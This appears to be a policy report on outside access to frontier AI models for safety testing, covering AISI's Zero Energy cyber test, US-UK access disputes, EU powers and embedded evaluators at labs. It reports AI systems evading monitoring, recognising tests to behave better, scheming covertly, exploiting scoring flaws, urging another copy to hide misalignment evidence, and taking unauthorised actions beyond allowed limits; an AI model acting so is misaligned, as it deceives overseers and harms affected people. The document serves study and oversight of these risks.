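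In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government is usually less open. Asked in January whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI may therefore have tested models it has never mentioned in public.

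### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cybersecurity test so far, called Zero Energy. It simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines.

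The designers of earlier AISI simulations planted a route to the goal. Zero Energy had no planted route, so nobody knew in advance whether a model could solve it. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no hints. A run counted as a success only if the model produced a particular administrator credential, which made the result easy to check.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two OpenAI models solved it every time they finished a run. The table combines figures from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

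| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

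AISI also observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report, notes that this supports OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. Without AISI's tests, outsiders would have had to take much of that judgement on trust.

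Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, so an ordinary customer could have afforded this experiment. But AISI tested the models without their cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public two weeks earlier with stricter limits, and customers need separate approval to use its cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. A customer running the same task on the public version would mainly have tested those limits rather than the model's abilities.

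A security company in OpenAI's Daybreak Red tier might have come closer, because the model refuses fewer requests in that tier. It would still have needed OpenAI's approval and would have had to build a test network that the model had never seen.

### What Zero Energy leaves open

The most important limitation came from an error in setting up the network, which gave the models more access to its internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. The results therefore show what the models can do once they have a foothold in a network, but are much weaker evidence of whether they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

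The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's in some respects. It had automated defences but no security team to watch for intruders or respond to them. AISI had to turn off one Windows protection because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network did not resemble a typical workplace, since it was small and had no real users or cloud services.

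AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure what the models could do if an attacker gave them better tools or a bigger budget, or had a skilled person guide them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI thinks the models' real abilities probably exceed what it has shared.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This advice can help British companies decide how urgently to replace their old systems, and the government could give it only because OpenAI had let AISI use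 the models in this way.

AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off. It had learned the value of this precaution from an earlier cybersecurity test of its own, in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident itself and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way. A lab that gives a government tester a powerful model has to trust the tester's security as well as its discretion.

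### The dispute of autumn 2026

AISI lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US order of June 12, 2026 cut off all foreign users. On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved US organisations without letting AISI test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report. The article also mentions fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers.

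*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, which makes it sound like the company's own choice. But Anthropic's announcement suggests that the US government had at least some part in the decision, since the company wrote that it was coordinating with the government to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

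AISI was also under pressure from Parliament. On September 7, committee chair Liam Byrne complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that his committee had waited almost two months for AISI to answer its request for a meeting. His letter concerned an inquiry into AI and work, not Mythos. Later that month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Byrne about the missing model but did not criticise Anthropic. According to the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that AISI was "in daily conversation" with Anthropic and other companies.

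On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22.

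A senior US official said that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in software that US agencies use, those agencies have an interest in fixing the flaws before more people learn about them, even people in a friendly government. A short delay would also do Britain little harm if AISI still got the model before launch.

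But Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already on the market when the request became public. AISI could presumably have used them as a paying customer, with the safeguards on, while it waited for permission to do the more informative tests. Withholding the models from AISI did little to stop foreigners from using the public versions, and it delayed the people who find weaknesses in the safeguards.

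The official also said the administration had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable unless US agencies tested those models even earlier. The request was not a legal order, but both companies had seen in June what the government could do to a lab that displeased it.

### The reversal, and what AISI has tested since

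The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had changed its mind and that labs could again give AISI models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news without confirmation from the White House or the two labs. The following day, Narayan said publicly that Britain had worked with the US government and the labs to retain its access, including at a meeting of AI developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. Stan (2026) writes in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying.

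Narayan named only one of the models AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This proved little about the dispute, because the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

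The Zero Energy results show that AISI can access OpenAI's models again. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after the reversal, and AISI tested the model with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off.

There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic. As of November 25, no entry in AISI's list of posts named an Anthropic model newer than Mythos 5, which came out in June. In December AISI said it planned to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, but did not name them. AISI may be testing newer Claude models privately, which would be consistent with the government's refusal to give a running commentary. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has confirmed this, so the public evidence shows AISI using the permission it gained from the reversal with only one of the two companies.

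### The European Union's power to demand access

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on labs that sell general-purpose models in the EU. These are models that can do many different kinds of task. The Act gives the European Commission the power, which AISI lacks, to enforce those duties from August 2, 2026.

The Commission would normally start by asking a lab for documents and information. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the lab about its internal tests and safeguards. Under Article 92, the Commission can then evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to tell whether the lab has obeyed the Act, or if it wants to investigate a Europe-wide risk from one of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in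 the abandoned US control on weights. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.

The Commission must consult a board of representatives from the member states before it evaluates a model. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can ask the lab for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and its request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. A lab that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the lab to reduce it, and can even restrict or recall the model.

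This power is only a few months old and largely untested. For example, it is not yet clear whether the Commission would accept ordinary API access or insist on a version of the model without safeguards, which the Act does not mention by name. That choice would determine whether its evaluators could run something like Zero Energy or only a stricter version of what a customer can do.

The Act also does not require labs to obtain a licence before launch. Its duties apply to models on the European market, so the Commission will mostly evaluate models after release. Labs that sign a separate, voluntary code of practice agree to prepare a safety report on a model before they launch it in the EU and to share the report with the AI Office.

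Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so it could argue that the Act did not apply to the model. The Commission could reply that the same model was on the European market all along as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells to the public. This reply would require Fable 5.1 to be on sale in Europe and to share an underlying model with Mythos 5.1, as the original Fable and Mythos did.

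The Next Web reported in the spring that the EU was also demanding Mythos to defend European computer systems, arguing that one American company should not have sole control of such an important security tool. Article 92 lets the Commission examine a model but not use it for defence, so the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for access to Mythos 5, much as Britain negotiates for access to models.

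### What other governments have

Australia, Canada, India and Japan each have a government institute that works on AI safety. None of these countries appears to have a legal power like the Commission's. Japan's 2025 AI law, for instance, relies on companies' cooperation and sets no fines. None of the four institutes had received Mythos Preview for testing in April 2026, if The Star is right that AISI was the only foreign institute that had.

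Some other governments have agreements with AISI instead. AISI announced a partnership with the Canadian institute in May 2024, and two years later it agreed with the Australian one to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June 2026. Through an agreement to share findings, Australian officials can learn what AISI found out about a model, but the agreement does not let Australia's own staff test that model on, say, the software that runs Australian hospitals.

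Britain's agreement with the United States went further. In April 2024 the two governments promised to test advanced models jointly and to share research and access to the models. That year their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. They were still working together in 2026, when they assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The White House's request in September therefore departed from an arrangement that the US government had agreed to under a different administration.

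Many of these institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 under a different name with ten members, including Australia, Canada, Japan, the EU, Britain and the United States, but not India. The members mainly share methods. In 2025 they ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. In July 2026 AISI reported on a meeting in Seoul where members continued to work out best practice.

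AISI has found that giving an agent more computing power during a test can change how capable it appears. Without common methods, two institutes could therefore test the same model with different amounts of computing power and reach different conclusions about its danger. The network can help them avoid this, but each member still has to get the model from a lab.

### Would a legal right have protected Britain?

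According to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign companies develop and host most of the strongest models, and AISI's agreements depend on those companies' goodwill and the US government's consent.

A British version of the EU's power would help if a lab refused to cooperate, but it would help less if the US government had forbidden the lab to share its models. Under the June 12 order, Anthropic would have faced criminal penalties in the United States for giving AISI its models without a licence, and a British fine would hardly have outweighed those. The Commission would have the same problem. A law that covers only models on the national market can also miss a model like Mythos 5.1, and a lab might respond to such a law by launching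 later in that country or not at all.

Access obtained through legal powers also differs from access a lab gives willingly. A lab that wants its tester to succeed will explain how the model works, remove safeguards and answer questions when something breaks, while a lab threatened with a fine has reason to supply only what the request specifies. To use compelled access well, a government needs staff who know what to ask for and have tests ready. AISI has built that expertise over three years, largely because labs let it practise on their models.

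The usual worry about voluntary access is that testers who depend on the labs' goodwill will go easy on them. AISI's public record gives some reassurance. On September 28, four days after news of the White House request, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders cannot see what AISI has chosen not to publish, and a legal right to access would make it easier for AISI to publish findings that a lab badly wanted to keep quiet.

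Britain has bargaining power because AISI is much better funded than the US testing centre, so the United States would lose useful work by excluding it for long. That probably protects Britain better than a fine would, but it doesn't help Canada or Japan, whose institutes have less to offer.

Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, any government can test it without permission. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, and Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models during 2027. A government without early access could then study these abilities on its own computers, but attackers would have them at the same time.

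## How much access do outside evaluators need, and how much do they get?

Independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, have no legal right to see a model, so what they can find out depends on what a lab shows them and for how long. Until autumn 2026, they usually had a few days to three weeks with a model before its launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let a few of them work inside the companies.

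### What each kind of access can reveal

An evaluator who has to wait for the public launch can test only the finished product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, request limits may leave too few results to support a conclusion, and people may already be misusing the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares post-launch access with three levels of access before launch.

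Charnock and colleagues define black-box access broadly, to include helpful-only models, checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The chain of thought can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back.

Black-box tests are poor at finding rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Grey-box access can provide log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each word, so the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box access can also allow fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed and so gives a better estimate of the worst the model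 could do.

Evaluators with white-box access can search for weaknesses more efficiently than by guessing at prompts, because they can use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. This access matters for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Charnock and colleagues think some backdoors would be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who had the whole training dataset. But the evidence for white-box testing came from open-weight models, and Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried it on closed ones.

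### Can a model recognise a test?

Frontier models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. An evaluator who misses this may approve a model that acts differently once customers have it. Evaluators with more access can learn much more about this problem.

**Outputs.** OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored at least 99.6% on every version of the test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had little reason to suspect sandbagging.

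Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the samples, it found at least moderate signs that GPT-5.5 suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the comparison samples. The model may therefore have answered honestly because it guessed what Apollo was looking for.

Reading a model's reasoning does not show whether its suspicion that it was being tested changed its behaviour. To find out, researchers can edit the reasoning and let the model continue from the edited version. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in a joint study of covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that removing remarks about tests from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model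 raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

In the same study, training o3 to follow rules against covert actions cut their rate from 13% to 0.4%. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the training made the models' awareness of tests more explicit, so part of the improvement may have come from models getting better at taking tests. Nobody could have checked this with standard black-box access, which does not let the user rewrite a model's reasoning.

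**Activations.** A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview using a tool that turns activations into words and probes, which are small classifiers built by comparing the model's activations on contrasting sets of prompts. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test 0.8% of the time, while these methods detected unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. A later Anthropic technique for describing activations in plain language detected signs of it 16% of the time.

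In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic then suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

These figures come from Anthropic's examination of its own models. Probes can misread activations, and the gap between 6.5% and 16% suggests that no method yet gives a reliable rate. Even so, the figures show that it is risky to treat a chain of thought that doesn't mention the test as proof that the model didn't notice it.

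### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo set out these results in May 2026, in a post written with AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies. It argued that evaluators should now assume that models recognise black-box tests and that this affects the results. If so, black-box tests cannot support a confident claim that a model will not deceive people or escape their control. Apollo made three recommendations:

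- Evaluators should at minimum get the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, and activations.
- If a lab can suppress a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
- Evaluators should get access equivalent to what the lab's own testers used, unless the lab can show that they do not need it or that an alternative works as well.

Apollo has an interest in this because it tests models for the labs and would benefit from better access. It also claims that training can change a model's outputs more easily than it can hide signs in the model's activations. That is plausible, but the post gives no direct evidence for it. Labs would need to keep checking it as they change their training methods.

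The third recommendation is the easiest to defend, because a lab that cites an internal experiment as evidence of safety has already accepted that the method is useful and built the tools for it. The remaining question is whether it can safely let others use those tools.

METR (2026) raised a related problem in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. It thought an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not check for this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

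### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues say an evaluator needs deep enough access to the model, information about how the lab built and tested it, and enough time. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, classifiers switched on or off | Fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to classifiers |
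| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, summary statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
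| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large improvements in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. An evaluator who knows these instructions can tell whether the model refused a request because of them or because of its training.

Charnock and colleagues intend the levels to make the EU's voluntary code of practice easier to apply. Under the code, labs should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. This is their interpretation of the code, and they acknowledge that the public information they relied on may not reflect the access labs provide in private.

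Apollo wants governments to treat access to activations as part of the state of the art when testing for loss of control, whereas Charnock and colleagues place it in AL3, beyond current practice. They believe that labs could already provide AL2. A lab could do so by offering more functions through an ordinary hosted connection, but to offer activations it would need much stronger protection against people reconstructing the model.

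More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for less of another. A lab that gives evaluators little time can partly compensate by sharing log-probabilities, because evaluators then need fewer samples. But hundreds of pages of internal test reports are not much use to an evaluator who has only a few days.

### How long evaluators have had

Some evaluators publish how long they worked on a model, and labs sometimes give dates in system cards, the documents they release alongside new models. The blogger miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from Claude, and checked some of them by hand.

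| Model and launch date | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
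| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the launch, but its evaluation ran for only three of those weeks. None of the evaluations in the table ran for the full 20 business days, so they were all too short to reach AL1. The table leaves out the many tests whose length nobody published, some of which may have been longer.

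Evaluators especially need time when they have to invent a new test. Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the model's launch and declined to give a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Anthropic could report that Apollo had examined the model, but readers got no conclusion from Apollo.

A hurried test can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Staff then reviewed the model's work and found it had completed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Without those completions, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If METR had skipped the review to meet a deadline, its estimate would have been about twice as high.

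Labs have a practical reason to keep tests short. They often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator that starts four weeks early may test a version considerably different from the one customers get. Access throughout training would ease this problem, since evaluators could develop their tests on early checkpoints and repeat them on the final model.

### From short tests to embedded evaluators

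An embedded evaluator has continuing access to a lab's internal models, documents and staff. METR had been moving towards this kind of access for about a year. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. According to METR (2025), it received the unredacted report and an internal critique, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

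The terms still favoured the labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several labs, and METR could publish it without their approval, which it had needed for some earlier evaluations. But any lab could have left the project without the public finding out, and METR generally did not point out where a lab had removed information.

OpenAI gave outsiders much deeper access that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated inside the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to cover that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

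METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran a separate pilot at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and their company-issued devices stayed in the building.

METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. This is good evidence for embedded evaluation, because an outsider testing the model through an API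 could not have examined the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to reveal what OpenAI removed from it.

#### Anthropic's three tiers

In September Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Reuters then reported that both labs were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish. METR responded by proposing that labs allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access.

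Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day, October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information from its reports but cannot veto the reports. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

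Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish the results. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty (Accenture's AI business) and talking to Hugging Face.

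Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). The comparison describes the examiners' daily work well but misleads about their power, because bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank did not choose, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

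#### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying evaluators would see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each evaluator's access depends on its task.

Six researchers from Apollo Research are to work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether its models covertly resist human control. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. They can study selected checkpoints, code, datasets and records of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). But they can talk only to authorised employees, whom OpenAI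 selects, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It can choose what to investigate within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

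Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI runs after training. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how the results affect decisions to release a model.

The company Goodfire will place interpretability specialists, who study how models work internally, inside OpenAI to monitor training and help correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

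The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in what evaluators may publish:

| Evaluator | Publication terms |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, including of supporting evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
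| Goodfire at OpenAI | Goodfire will publish some findings as the work progresses |

Apollo negotiated an agreement that OpenAI would not withhold data or remove passages simply because they were unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) points out that redactions may leave other people unable to check how Apollo reached those conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and Apollo may find it hard to tell whether a stated reason is the real one.

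Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations, such as a serious problem an OpenAI engineer mentions, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives the company a reason not to refuse too often.

#### Is this employee-level access?

METR's access at Anthropic comes close, apart from the three excluded categories. OpenAI's agreements are much narrower than what Altman promised. According to thezvi, the evaluators can't access OpenAI's internal chat system, and none of the assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that shortly before leaving, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements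 in access, although Altman had already promised far more.

Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator and can approve members of many of the teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of the criticism. The terms would be reasonable for a first trial, and OpenAI calls the work a first phase. That defense depends on OpenAI extending the access when these short engagements end.

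Payment is another possible source of influence. METR does not accept payment for its work with labs, though METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. It is unclear who pays the other embedded evaluators. Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, because it still depends on the lab to invite it back.

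It is also unclear who can end the new agreements early and whether the public would be told why. In METR's early 2026 project, a company could withdraw without announcing it. Requiring both sides to announce an early exit and give at least a general reason would put little burden on a cooperative lab and make it harder to remove an evaluator over an unwelcome finding.

### Secrets, theft and staff time

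Labs worry that outside evaluators will reveal trade secrets. Log-probabilities can help someone infer a model's size and parts of its architecture, and an evaluator who visits several labs may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. But evaluators sometimes need the information that labs want to keep secret. For example, an evaluator who relies on a model's written reasoning needs to know how much the model can reason without writing anything down. This depends partly on the model's architecture, and METR cannot see that information at Anthropic.

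Deeper access also creates more opportunities for theft. The study by Hurel and colleagues came from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce rated six kinds of access, ranging from queries to the use of a lab's computing infrastructure, against seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. The last is easy to overlook, but attackers can use forgotten accounts to get in.

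The taskforce proposes precautions for each risk and assigns them to the lab, the evaluator or both. The precautions follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and setting a date when it ends. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them, and records of every file evaluators open.

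Evaluators can also improve their own security. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes security tests at least once a year and a system that looks for suspicious logins and unusual access to data. These are METR's own claims, but a lab can ask to check them before it shares anything.

The labs' concern has some basis. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. It attributed the incidents partly to how the tests were set up. The incidents are a reason to isolate such tests from the internet, as AISI did with Zero Energy, but they don't justify refusing an evaluator a document or an interview.

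#### Testing inside secure hardware

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way for evaluators to study a model's internal computations without receiving its weights. The proposal has three parts. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data even while a computer is processing it. An interface lets the evaluator run approved kinds of analysis on the model. A controlled exit limits what information can leave, so that the evaluator cannot copy the model piece by piece.

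An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can tell when it is being tested could submit a probe to a system that runs it on the model's activations and returns the scores but not the weights. The lab would not have to trust her with the model, but both sides would have to trust the system's hardware and the rules for what information can leave it.

According to the proposal's analysis, the basic hardware is ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues also warn that protected computing can be slow and cumbersome for work on this scale. A small pilot would show whether the exit controls leave evaluators enough information to do useful research. Even a successful system would protect only what is inside the computer, not what an embedded evaluator hears in meetings, so labs would still need confidentiality agreements and limits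 on evaluators working for rivals.

Evaluations also take up employees' time, often just before a launch, because somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and review reports for secrets. Charnock and colleagues recommend that one person coordinate each evaluation and that both sides use standard terms instead of negotiating every detail. Continuing access may also save time after the first few months. OpenAI staff had to accompany METR and Redwood's researchers around the building during the summer pilot, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic have their own computers and offices.

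### Researchers without a contract

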